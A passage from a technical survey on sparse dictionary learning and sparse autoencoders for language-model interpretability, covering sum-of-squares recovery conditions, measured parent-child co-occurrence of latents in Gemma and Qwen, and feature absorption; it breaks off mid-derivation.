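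A proof about real vectors also holds for the table if it uses only low-degree polynomials and the fact that squares are non-negative. Barak and colleagues show that the inequality above has such a proof. The table therefore behaves as if it described vectors close to the columns and their negatives, and the error in P cannot cause the failures that it causes in a local search.

The remaining step is to extract one column from a table that mixes them all. Barak and colleagues reweight the table by the square of a product of about log n random linear functions of w. With a small but not negligible probability, this product is much larger at one column than at all the others, and the top eigenvector of the reweighted average of wwᵀ is then close to that column. Repeating this finds the other columns. A product of log n factors requires a table of degree about log n, so the running time is quasi-polynomial,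 n^(O(log n)). If τ is at most n^(−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the algorithm can instead build the weights from samples, using products of ⟨y, w⟩², and run in polynomial time. This is similar to the idea behind M, which uses two samples as weights.

Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, removed the logarithm for constant τ. They add a constraint that spreads the table evenly over all the columns, instead of reweighting it until it concentrates on one. In the simplest case they then compute the average of ⟨g, w⟩wwᵀ for a random vector g, and a slight bias towards one column is enough to make that column the top eigenvector. For constant accuracy and overcompleteness, the running time is n^(O(d)) with d constant, which made this the first polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete dictionaries in which a constant fraction of features can be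 active. But the moment conditions are the same as before, and τ must be at most d^(−O(d)).

These algorithms accept far denser samples than the √n limit of incoherence-based methods, but nobody could run them at the scale of a language model. In 4,096 dimensions, the fourth-moment tensor alone has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. In *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs*, Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues (2016) call large semidefinite programs prohibitively slow even when their size is polynomial, and replace them with eigenvector computations for some problems, including decomposing tensors with random components. Schramm and Steurer's similar spectral algorithm for dictionary learning recovers 99% of the columns from about m³ samples, with an error that shrinks with τ, as long as τ is below a fixed constant. But it requires linearly independent columns, which excludes overcomplete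 dictionaries.

### Testing the conditions on a hierarchy

Suppose feature i is active with probability qᵢ and always has the coefficient +sᵢ or −sᵢ, with random signs. Its d-th moment is qᵢsᵢᵈ, which equals 1 if sᵢ = qᵢ^(−1/d). For d divisible by 4, the pairwise moment of parent and child is then

E[xₚ^(d/2) x꜀^(d/2)] = P(both active) / √(qₚq꜀).

In a strict hierarchy, P(both active) = q꜀, so this equals √(q꜀/qₚ) for every such d. It is √0.5, or 0.71, for the standing pair and 0.1 for a child that is active on only 1% of its parent's samples.

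In their proofs, Barak and colleagues use a stricter definition, which bounds every mixed moment of degree d by τ. The largest of these moments for a strict pair is E[xₚ²x꜀^(d−2)], which equals (q꜀/qₚ)^(2/d) and approaches 1 as the degree increases. They show that the two definitions agree up to a power of τ, and a strict hierarchy reaches the largest gap between them that this result allows.

| Pair | Pairwise moment | Largest mixed moment, d = 8 |
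|---|---|---|
| Independent (1% and 0.5% of samples) | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Soft hierarchy (80% of child samples include the parent) | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Strict, child covers half of the parent | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Strict, child covers 1% of the parent | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Siblings that never fire together | 0 | 0 |

At d = 8, the theorem's worst-case bound requires τ below about 1/4,000 with the sharpest constants that Barak and colleagues mention. Even the independent pair is too dense to meet this bound, so the table is better for comparing pairs than for deciding which would pass.

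The calculation also assumes that we can scale each feature separately, which the definition does not generally allow because it fixes both the column lengths and the d-th moments at 1. Multiplying a coefficient by sᵢ means dividing its column by sᵢ, so the column no longer has unit length. The figures of 0.71 and 0.1 therefore describe data in which the rarer feature fires more strongly, by a factor of (qₚ/q꜀)^(1/d).

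Barak and colleagues' results still hold if the d-th moments lie anywhere between two positive constants. With equal strengths, the d-th moments of the parent and child in the running example differ by a factor of 2, so their scaling is not a problem, but their pairwise moment of 0.71 is far too large. A child present in only 1% of its parent's occurrences has a smaller pairwise moment, but its d-th moment is 100 times smaller than the parent's. If we rescale the coefficients to equalise the d-th moments, the child's dictionary column becomes 0.56 times as long as the parent's at d = 8. When columns differ in length, the original algorithm recovers only the longest ones. An adapted version can also recover shorter ones if the columns are sufficiently incoherent. Making a child rarer therefore helps it satisfy the pairwise condition but worsens its fit to the normalisation.

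The stricter definition rules out even this case. It requires one rescaling, shared by all features, to give unit moments at every lower even degree as well. If coefficients have fixed strength, all features must then be equally frequent. A strict child that is as frequent as its parent is always active with it, so their pairwise moment is 1.

### Where the peaks are

These are sufficient conditions, so violating them doesn't prove that the method fails. For two orthogonal features and d = 4 we can check the polynomial directly. With values of ±1 and w at an angle θ from the parent's direction,

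P(w) = qₚ cos⁴θ + 6 P(both active) cos²θ sin²θ + q꜀ sin⁴θ.

The child's direction is a local maximum only if P(parent | child) is below ⅓, and the parent's only if P(child | parent) is below ⅓. For the standing pair these probabilities are 1 and ½, so neither direction is a peak, and the peaks lie 35° on either side of the parent's direction. If the child fires only 1% of the time that the parent does, the parent's direction becomes a peak but the child's still doesn't. The child's direction would also become a peak if the child fired 3.2 times as strongly as the parent, because the two fourth moments would then be equal and the pairwise moment of 0.1 would be small enough. Per-feature scaling assumes this case.

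A higher degree, which overcomplete dictionaries require, makes matters worse. It sharpens the peaks at the columns but also magnifies the samples in which both features are active and their contributions add up. With equal strengths and d = 16, the direction halfway between the parent and the 1% child has a larger moment than the parent itself. (The same thing eventually happens to independent features, which is why τ has to shrink so quickly as d grows.)

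Both true columns are still stationary points of the degree-4 polynomial P, meaning that P has zero slope there. For the standing pair, they are the only two stationary directions at right angles to each other. A method that looked for an orthogonal set of stationary points, rather than for peaks, would find them.

Related results exist for independent component analysis (ICA), the older problem of recovering statistically independent sources from linear mixtures. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022) replaces independence with restrictions on higher-order moments or on cumulants, which are combinations of moments that vanish between independent variables. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that pairwise mean independence, under which knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another, is the weakest notion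 of independence that is enough to identify the mixture. In the paper's simulations, enforcing full independence could make the estimates worse.

A strict hierarchy with random signs satisfies this condition. When the child is active, the parent must be active too, but the parent's coefficient still averages to zero. The method of Ribot and colleagues searches over orthogonal matrices, so it can find no more features than there are dimensions. Within that limit, random signs allow recovery despite a good deal of dependence in the support.

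### Non-negative values

Language-model features probably don't have random signs, and without them the third condition on the moments fails even for independent features. If coefficients are 0 or 1, E[xᵢxⱼ] is the probability that both features are active, which is positive unless the two exclude each other. Barak and colleagues can relax the requirement that such moments be exactly zero, but the moments must still shrink as a power of n.

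Multiplying whole samples by random signs doesn't help, because xᵢ and xⱼ change sign together, leaving their product unchanged. Subtracting the mean removes E[xᵢxⱼ] for independent features but leaves E[xᵢ³xⱼ³] positive, since the centred values are still skewed. Barak and colleagues instead use the symmetrising trick described earlier, replacing y with the difference of two samples, y − y′. If the features are independent, this makes all non-square moments zero.

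For dependent features they have to assume the rest. Symmetry of each coefficient separately does not make the mixed moments vanish, and after differencing,

E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)] = 2 Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For the standing pair, this is 0.0099. The fourth-degree moment with one factor of the parent and three of the child is also 0.0099, because the differences are only −1, 0 or 1. Scaled to unit fourth moments, it is 0.84, but the theorem requires a value close to zero. Giving every feature an independent random sign in every sample would fix this, but that requires already knowing the features.

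Non-negative values also violate the weaker condition from ICA. Knowing that the child is active raises the parent's expected coefficient from 0.01 to 1, so the pair is no longer mean-independent. As a result, P(w) on the raw data for the standing pair at d = 4 now has a single peak, 41° from the parent and 49° from the child, close to the direction of Aₚ + A꜀.

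## Measured co-occurrence and hierarchy in language models

The theorems make assumptions about features, but researchers can't observe features directly in a language model and can only count how often the latents of a trained SAE fire together. For pairs of latents that look like a parent and a child, these counts show far more dependence than most of the theorems allow. However, an SAE can hide co-occurrence between features or create co-occurrence that the features don't have.

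### Converting published measures to lift

Few papers report lift. Some use the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. For rare latents it is roughly (lift − 1)√(pᵢpⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are their frequencies. Others use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), the logarithm of the lift divided by minus the logarithm of the joint frequency. This can be turned around:

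lift = P(i and j active)^(−NPMI).

Both measures are 0 when two latents fire independently and reach 1 only if they always fire together. Papers on hierarchy mostly use P(parent | child), which *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) calls activation coverage.

| Pair | P(parent \| child) | Lift | Phi | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (1% and 0.5% of samples) | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft hierarchy (80% of child samples include the parent) | 0.8 | 80 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
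| Strict, the standing pair | 1 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Strict, child active on only 0.01% of samples | 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Strict, parent active on 25% of samples | 1 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

A search for pairs with high phi or NPMI will therefore miss parent-child pairs in which the child is rare or the parent is very broad. Coverage finds all of these, but it also picks up unrelated pairs, because a latent that fires on every token covers every other latent.

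### Latents that fire in the same text

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, through Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. They recorded which latents fired in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, where an average of 41 fire on each token (a word or part of a word). They counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same 256-token block, and collected up to four blocks from each of 50,000 documents.

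They then grouped the latents by co-occurrence alone. With two groups, one is active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three groups, the English group splits into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

This kind of structure is fairly harmless to the theorems. Suppose half of all text is code and mathematics, each feature is active in only one half, and features are otherwise independent. Two features from the same half then have a lift of 2, and two from different halves have a lift of 0, so a theorem with τ = 2 still applies. A topic that fills a share s of the text gives its features a lift of 1/s, so the topic must be as narrow as 1% of the text to reach the lift of the standing pair. Even then, P(j active | i active) is the frequency of j within the topic, which may be small, whereas it is 1 when i is a strict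 child of j.

These counts are hard to compare with the theorems because they are made over blocks, while a sample in the theorems is the activation at a single token. An average latent in this SAE fires on 0.25% of tokens. If those firings were spread at random, it would appear in 47% of blocks, and its lift with any other latent could not exceed 2.1. Real firings cluster by topic, so the share of blocks is probably lower and the maximum lift higher. Counting by block can also create co-occurrence, since latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" may often share a block without ever firing on the same token.

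The paper's main result is that latents that co-occur also point in similar directions. A classifier can predict a latent's group from its direction with accuracy 74 standard deviations above what random directions give. In a second test, the agreement between the groups and clusters formed from the directions alone is 954 standard deviations above chance. These figures show that the link is real, but they don't measure how strongly the latents co-occur.

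The theorems make separate assumptions about the directions and the supports. In the refinement step of Arora and colleagues (2015), for example, a strict hierarchy did little harm because the large conditional probability was multiplied by a small inner product. If features that co-occur also have similar directions, both factors are large for the same pairs.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, using an SAE with 65,536 latents. They counted a latent as present in a document if it fired on any token, and computed the NPMI of every pair. To find surprising correlations, they kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 whose written labels had little similarity. At that threshold, two latents that co-occur in 1% of documents have a lift of at least 16, and two that co-occur in 0.1% have a lift of at least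 63.

The label filter removes pairs such as "dog" and "pet" by design, and with them most hierarchies, but much dependence remains. In 5,000 documents from the Pile, latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software, because the Pile contains many Stack Exchange-style discussions. Latents for biography co-occurred with latents for category labels, which come from Wikipedia pages. In a set of internet comments, latents for offensive language co-occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. The make-up of a dataset can therefore produce large lifts even when neither concept is a kind of the other.

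NPMI is unreliable for latents that fire in very few documents. If two latents each fire in only one of 5,000 documents, and it is the same document, their NPMI is 1. Among 1,000 such latents, about 100 of the roughly 500,000 pairs would match by chance. Jiang and colleagues checked their pairs by having a language model judge separately whether each concept was present in a document, then recomputing NPMI from those judgements. Their pairs generally scored higher than pairs proposed by a language model or a topic model. This is one of the few measurements that doesn't depend on when latents fire, but it covers only pairs that were first found using the latents, so it would miss any correlation that doesn't appear in the SAE's activations.

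### Feature splitting

The first sign of hierarchy in SAEs came from training them at different widths. A broad latent often splits into several narrower ones in a wider SAE, which Bricken and colleagues (2023) called *feature splitting*. For example, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, describe a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for periods, commas and question marks. In Chanin and colleagues' example, "math" splits into "algebra" and "geometry". *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* reproduces the effect in SAEs trained on text embeddings, so it isn't limited to activations inside a language model.

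Luo and colleagues take splitting as direct evidence that language models represent concepts hierarchically, while some researchers see it as a defect because it suggests that no SAE width gives the right set of units. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, which examined which latents fire together and found that abstract latents act as hubs connected to more specialised ones.

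To extract the hierarchy, Luo and colleagues train four SAEs of increasing width together and assign most latents a parent in the next narrower SAE. In one resulting tree, a latent for science, technology and research has a child for scientific disciplines. That child has two children, one for words such as "science" and "scientists" and one for discipline names such as biology and physics. Another tree starts from a general latent for time and separates days from longer periods, then "today" and "tonight" from parts of the day.

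Splitting can also happen without a hierarchy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour. In Llama 3.1 8B, these concepts lie along curves or surfaces rather than single directions. An SAE can cover a curve with latents that each respond to one stretch of it, and a wider SAE can divide the same curve into shorter stretches. The latents for these shorter stretches would look like children of a broader latent, but the boundaries between them need not correspond to anything in the model. Bhalla and colleagues note that different training runs may divide the same curve in different, equally valid ways.

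I think both accounts are probably right for different latents, and Luo and colleagues' experiments with other tree shapes fit that reading. They compared how well the firing of children predicts the firing of parents. Their standard method leaves 20% of latents without a parent and mispredicts 21.3 parents. That error rises to 24.0 when every latent must have a parent, and to 22.8 when each parent can have at most two children.

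According to Li and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Park, Choe and colleagues found that hierarchically related concepts have orthogonal representations and that categories form polytopes. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes the shapes as simplices, the generalisation of triangles and tetrahedra. If a parent and child are orthogonal, they satisfy incoherence, and the calculations for the standing pair assumed as much. But orthogonality doesn't determine how often the two are active together.

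Even the incoherence of siblings depends on what we count as the feature. Four orthogonal sibling directions form a regular simplex. If we make their common centre the parent and describe each sibling by its offset from the centre, the cosine between any two offsets is −⅓. Both descriptions produce the same activations, but in a model with thousands of dimensions, a cosine of −⅓ is far outside the range allowed by the incoherence-based theorems.

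### How often a child fires with its parent

Luo and colleagues also provide the most useful counts, which come from a baseline for their own method. They separately trained four ordinary SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. They then matched each latent to a parent in the next narrower SAE, the one with the most similar encoder weights, and counted how often parent and child fired on the same token. Counting by token matches the theorems' definition of a sample.

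The table below adds an estimate of lift. If 50 latents are active on a typical token, the average latent fires on 2.4% of tokens in an SAE with 2,048 latents and 0.6% in one with 8,192. Dividing P(parent | child) by these two frequencies gives the range in the last column. This assumes that the average P(parent | child) is the same at every width and that parents fire as often as other latents in their SAE.

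| Model and layer | Active latents | P(parent \| child) | P(child \| parent) | Estimated lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 27–107 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 50 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 27–108 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 80 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 16–65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 13–51 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 30–119 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 50 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 13–51 |

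We can partly check the assumption about frequencies. For any pair, P(parent | child) divided by P(child | parent) equals the parent's frequency divided by the child's. The ratio of the averages is 1.7 to 2.0. We would expect about 2 for average latents, since doubling the width with the same number of latents active halves the average frequency.

The lift is also the smallest τ for which P(parent | child) ≤ τk/m, if we take k and m from the parent's SAE. Theorems that treat τ as a small constant do not cover values between 13 and 119. The true m is unknown, and if it is larger than the SAE's width while k is about the same, the required τ is even larger. Raising the number of active latents from 50 to 100 roughly halves the lift, but only because every latent becomes more frequent while the conditional probability hardly changes.

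The measured averages also violate conditions on the conditional probability itself, by a similar margin. For 16,384 features, the cap of Chen and colleagues, 1/√m, is 0.0078. The Gemma average at layer 13 is 85 times that, and the Qwen average is 40 times. In the standing example, the clustering method of Arora and colleagues tolerated a parent that was active in up to 20% of its child's samples, and all the averages exceed that limit too. The fourth-moment polynomial allows more co-occurrence. With random signs, equal strengths and orthogonal directions, a child's direction is a peak of the polynomial if P(parent | child) is below ⅓. The average Qwen pair would just meet this condition, but the average Gemma pair would not.

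The hierarchy in these SAEs is soft. In Gemma, a third of child firings happen without the parent, and parents also fire without any of their children quite often. Luo and colleagues predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was. At layer 13, with about 50 latents active, this prediction was wrong for 36 parents on average. If a third of the 40 or so active children that have a parent fire without it, they account for at most 14 of these errors. The other 22 or more would be parents that fired without any of their children, which is nearly half of the active parents. Such firings would help methods that recover a parent from samples where its child is absent.

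In Luo and colleagues' method, P(parent | child) rises to between 0.75 and 0.80 in Gemma, but only to 0.35 in Qwen. The higher figures are partly a product of the training objective, which encourages parents and children to agree. It penalises the difference between a parent's output and the sum of its children's outputs, and sometimes replaces one with the other during reconstruction. The probability stays well below 1 despite this, which is more telling, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether the method or the model's own structure is responsible.

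I would not give much weight to the difference between Gemma and Qwen, because their SAE latents may not be comparable. The Qwen SAEs explain 99% of the variance in their activations, while the Gemma SAEs explain 71% to 76%. There are no counts of this kind for a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B. Jiang and colleagues measured co-occurrence in that model, but only within whole documents.

### Coverage without a shared meaning

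One latent can have perfect coverage of another without being a more general version of it. Cao and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The first involves latents that fire very often. One latent in their SAE is active on about 20% of tokens and has no recognisable meaning, yet it perfectly covers most of the interpretable latents they list as its children.

The second involves weak activations. A latent for time fires on weekdays and on words such as "today" and "morning". It has three children by coverage. Two are more specific time latents, one of which fires on "Monday". The third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". It qualifies as a child because the time latent is also weakly active on those words, and coverage counts any value above zero.

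These two examples come from a Tree SAE, which sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active. Coverage for assigned pairs is therefore perfect by construction and does not measure the language model. Cao and colleagues also find the same problem in a Matryoshka SAE, which trains each nested group of latents to reconstruct the activation on its own. One latent in that SAE had a coverage of 0.98 for a child with a different meaning.

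They propose a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and treat the probe's direction d* as the true direction of the child's concept. With d_c and d_p as the decoder directions of the child and the parent, the score is

min(⟨d*, d_c⟩, ⟨d*, d_p⟩).

A high score means both latents help build the child's concept. The political latent fails because the time latent has little in common with its probe. In larger tests, a pair passes if both latents are among the five whose directions best match the probe.

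The reconstruction condition alone isn't enough either. For the "Monday" latent, a latent for numerical prefixes matches the probe better than the time latent does. The prefix latent fires on "Mon" and "Poly", so it shares part of a token with "Monday" but not its meaning. Excluding it requires coverage.

How well the new condition captures meaning depends on the probe. One way to build a probe is to subtract the average of all other samples from the average of the child's samples. For the standing pair, this gives A꜀ + 0.995Aₚ, which has a cosine of about 0.7 with the parent. Any feature that always accompanies the child at full strength would score the same, whether or not it is related in meaning. A trained classifier might give the parent much less weight, since the child's direction is enough to tell the samples apart. So the condition removes weak and incidental parents, but it could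 accept two unrelated concepts that always appear together, and it might reject a real parent.

The Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. Besides the gate on child activations, its loss sums the reconstruction errors after each level of the tree, so the parents must reconstruct as much as they can before their children contribute. Cao and colleagues argue that, as a result, either the parent and child both align with the concept or the parent learns the child's concept directly; in the second case, the two features do not form a hierarchy.

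They also tested the method on GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, using SAEs with about 24,000 latents, 32 to 80 of them active. For each SAE, they sampled 100 parents and measured the proportion of parent–child pairs that passed. This proportion was substantially higher for the Tree SAE than for ordinary top-k SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and SAEs based on matching pursuit, which choose their active latents one at a time. Because the Tree SAE's training rewards the properties that the test measures, I take this as evidence that the method does what it was designed to do. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2's features form trees, and some of the Tree SAE's pairs still fail the reconstruction condition.

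The ordinary top-k SAEs provide better evidence about the language model, because nothing in their training favours hierarchy. In these SAEs, pairs with higher coverage passed the reconstruction test more often, so coverage is informative on average, though it can mislead for a particular pair.

Cao and colleagues also measured the angle between parents and children with perfect coverage. The average absolute cosine was 0.060 in a top-k SAE and 0.044 in a Tree SAE, compared with about 0.029 for random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The pairs are therefore close to orthogonal, as Park and colleagues' result would suggest. However, some may be spurious pairs of the kind just described, which would be nearly orthogonal anyway.

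### From latents to features

Suppose a count shows that the parent's latent fires on 66% of the tokens where the child's latent fires, as in Gemma. At least three different situations would produce this number for the standing pair:

- The hierarchy is soft. The parent feature is present in 66% of the child's samples and the SAE detects it perfectly. The lift is 66.
- The hierarchy is strict, but the parent's latent misses 34% of the parent's samples at random. The lift between latents is still 100, because the misses reduce the joint frequency and the parent's frequency by the same factor.
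- The hierarchy is strict, and the parent's latent fails on 34% of the child's samples but never when the parent is alone. This is absorption, and the lift between latents is 80.

Coverage can't distinguish these cases, and lift could do so only if we knew the parent's true frequency. The distinction matters little for the theorems, since all three need a τ of 66 or more. But under complete absorption the two latents would never fire together, so their lift would be 0 and a strict parent and child would look just like two mutually exclusive siblings.

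Comparing latents from different SAEs, as Luo and colleagues do, reduces this problem. Within one SAE, the sparsity penalty favours turning off a parent when its child fires. It doesn't favour this when the two latents are in different SAEs, although the narrower SAE can still absorb the parent into another of its own latents. However, a supposed child may be a copy of its parent. In the layer-13 baseline, P(child | parent) averages 0.34, so at most about a third of the pairs can be exact copies.

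The sparsity penalty also affects siblings, which are latents with the same parent. Cao and colleagues report that siblings fire together less than 3% of the time, and take this as a sign that they cover different cases. Luo and colleagues find no increase in sibling co-activation over their baseline, and point out that the penalty discourages such co-activation. A low rate may therefore come from the training rather than the features. It also doesn't necessarily mean that siblings are independent. If the 3% is a conditional probability, it is still at least nine times the frequency of an average latent in these SAEs.

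*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests a related assumption, that latents simply record which features are present. If they did, adding an independent feature to an input would add latents and remove none. In a controlled setting with known features, the paper compares the latents that fire when two features are both present to those that fire for each feature alone. Sufficiently wide SAEs behave consistently in this test. If a latent stopped firing when a second feature appeared, a count of co-occurring latents would miss the feature it tracked, even if the model still represented that feature.

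The opposite error occurs when one concept is spread over several latents. Suppose colour terms make up 1% of the text, their hues lie evenly around a circle, and the SAE covers the circle with four latents pointing north, east, south and west. Each latent fires on half of the colour terms, and neighbouring latents fire together on a quarter of them. Neighbouring latents therefore have a lift of 0.0025/0.005² = 100, the same as the standing pair, although they represent only one concept. Opposite latents have a lift of 0. If the SAE instead uses a separate latent for each range of hues, every pair has a lift of 0.

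Bhalla and colleagues find a mixture of these patterns in real SAEs, with some latents specialised for part of a curve and others redundant. To find the groups, they fit an Ising model, which assigns each pair of latents a coupling that accounts for the other latents. The coupling is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Lift does not account for other latents. For example, two siblings that fire independently of each other when their parent is active, and never fire otherwise, have a lift of 1 divided by the parent's frequency, but they have no direct coupling once the model includes the parent.

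A coupling still describes latents, and it can't show whether a group of them represents one continuous concept or several related ones. To determine that, we need evidence independent of the SAE about which features are present. Human or machine labels can provide this evidence for concepts we can already name. Synthetic data provides it for every feature, which is one reason *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds correlation and hierarchy into artificial activations.

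## Feature absorption in trained sparse autoencoders

The word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for the word is a strict child of a feature for the letter. Chanin and colleagues used hierarchies of this kind to check whether SAEs trained on real language models keep a parent's latent active when a child is present. In every SAE they tested, the parent's latent sometimes failed to activate.

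### The "starts with S" latent

Their main example comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma-2-2B. One of these SAEs, at layer 3, has about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 59 are active per token. Its latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. It has an F1 score of 0.81, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) with recall (the share of S-words on which it fires). However, it does not fire on "short", while latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", does.

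The language model can still spell "short", so the information must be somewhere in the activation. To find it, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier whose weights give a direction for "starts with S". The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so on "short" it adds roughly as much of the S direction as the main latent normally would.

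To check that the model uses this contribution, they ablated latents, setting each one's activation to zero and measuring how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect of even 0.5. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, so this "short" latent had absorbed the S feature for this word.

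Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. For latent 6510, these would all be words starting with S, and they would not show that the latent fails to fire on "short".

### Measuring absorption

First letters make a good test because the spelling determines the correct label, regardless of the SAE or how anyone interprets its latents. It also helps that Gemma-2-2B, given a few solved examples, names a new word's first letter with high accuracy. Chanin and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the new word's token. They trained probes for the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing.

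For each letter, they first compared the probe with the SAE latent whose encoder direction matched it best. No latent did as well as the probes. Latents in sparser SAEs had high precision and low recall, while those in denser SAEs had low precision and high recall. Average F1 was highest with 25–50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, but the best number differed from letter to letter.

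Low recall does not by itself prove absorption, because a letter may have several latents. One layer-0 SAE has separate latents for lower-case and capital L, for example, which is ordinary feature splitting and fairly harmless. Chanin and colleagues therefore add latents to a letter's set for as long as each new one raises F1 by more than 0.03. They then measure absorption as follows:

1. Find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's latents fires.
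2. Estimate the ablation effect of each active latent on those tokens.
3. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.
4. Divide the count by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The thresholds came from inspecting examples, and Chanin and colleagues say that any required lead between 0.5 and 3 would work as well. They consider the resulting rate an underestimate because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. The metric also fails in Gemma's later layers because, around layer 18, the model copies the letter information to the end of the prompt, after which ablating at the word itself changes nothing.

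*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, adapts the metric to include partial absorption and groups of absorbing latents. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), this version replaces the required lead in ablation effect with a threshold of 0.4 on how much of the probe's direction the absorbing latents supply. Rates from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

Chanin and colleagues applied the original metric to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, up to layer 17. They also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Some of these used an L1 penalty and others kept a fixed number of latents active. Absorption appeared in all the SAEs they tested. The rate was higher in wider and in sparser SAEs, varied widely between letters and showed no clear trend across layers.

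The absorption rate can be large. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured a rate of 0.49 for a standard design, BatchTopK, with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of samples, so the number of active latents can differ between tokens. Widening an SAE can make absorption worse, because the extra latents include more word-level ones that can absorb the general features. This is awkward because a researcher who suspects that an SAE is missing features would naturally train a wider one.

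### Why absorption lowers the loss

If the two features in the running example have orthogonal unit directions and coefficients of 1, a sample containing both is Aₚ + A꜀. With one latent for each feature, both latents have activation 1 on this sample, so the L1 penalty is 2λ.

Alternatively, the child's latent can have the direction (Aₚ + A꜀)/√2. It then reconstructs a child sample on its own with an activation of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The parent's latent must be inactive on child samples. Encoder weights of Aₚ − A꜀ achieve this, since they give 1 when the parent is alone and 0 when both features are present. Both solutions reconstruct every sample perfectly, but this one lowers the average penalty on the pair by 20% and the average number of active latents by a third.

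An SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active on each sample has no L1 penalty, but absorption still frees one latent whenever the child feature is present. The SAE can use that latent for another feature and so reduce its reconstruction error.

Chanin and colleagues also show that the loss falls steadily along a path from the faithful solution to full absorption. They define *δ-absorption*, with δ between 0 and 1, by these weights:

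- The parent's latent has encoder Aₚ − δA꜀ and decoder Aₚ.
- The child's latent has encoder A꜀ and decoder A꜀ + δAₚ.

On a child sample the two activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the output is

(1 − δ)Aₚ + (A꜀ + δAₚ) = Aₚ + A꜀.

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the sum of the activations is 2 − δ. The average penalty therefore falls as δ increases, at a rate proportional to the probability that parent and child are active together. Absorption lowers the total loss for any positive λ because it adds no reconstruction error.

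In this version, the sum falls from 2 to 1 because the child's decoder column grows longer than 1. With columns of unit length, the sum is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to √2 as δ rises from 0 to 1. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for unit-length columns, so the conclusion doesn't depend on letting the columns grow.

The argument also requires orthogonal features with coefficients of exactly 1, a child that never occurs alone, an SAE without biases, and remaining latents that handle all other features perfectly. It covers only one family of weights. It shows that the faithful solution is not a local minimum of the L1 loss, but it does not show that training must end at δ = 1.

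Equal coefficients affect how complete the absorption is. If the parent's strength varies, a single latent cannot match every child sample. Suppose it ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 while the child's stays at 1. With δ = 0.5, the parent's latent activates between 0 and 1, the reconstruction is still exact, and the average L1 penalty on a child sample is 1.62 instead of 2. The parent's latent fires too weakly rather than not at all. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption, and it also occurs in their toy models.

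The saving also depends on how strong the two features are relative to each other. If we treat the probe as the feature, the cosine of 0.12 for "short" suggests that the word's own direction is about eight times as strong as the S direction. Combining the two then saves 94% of the parent's activation on each child sample, compared with 59% when they are equally strong. In this model, a weak general feature is especially easy to absorb when it accompanies a strong specific one.

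### Absorption in a soft hierarchy

The parent–child pairs measured in Gemma were mostly soft, with the parent's latent missing from about a third of the child's firings. We can extend the calculation to this case. When the child occurs alone, a latent with δ-absorption wrongly adds δAₚ to the output, for a squared error of δ². Writing P for P(parent | child) and keeping the columns at unit length, the loss within this family of weights is lowest when

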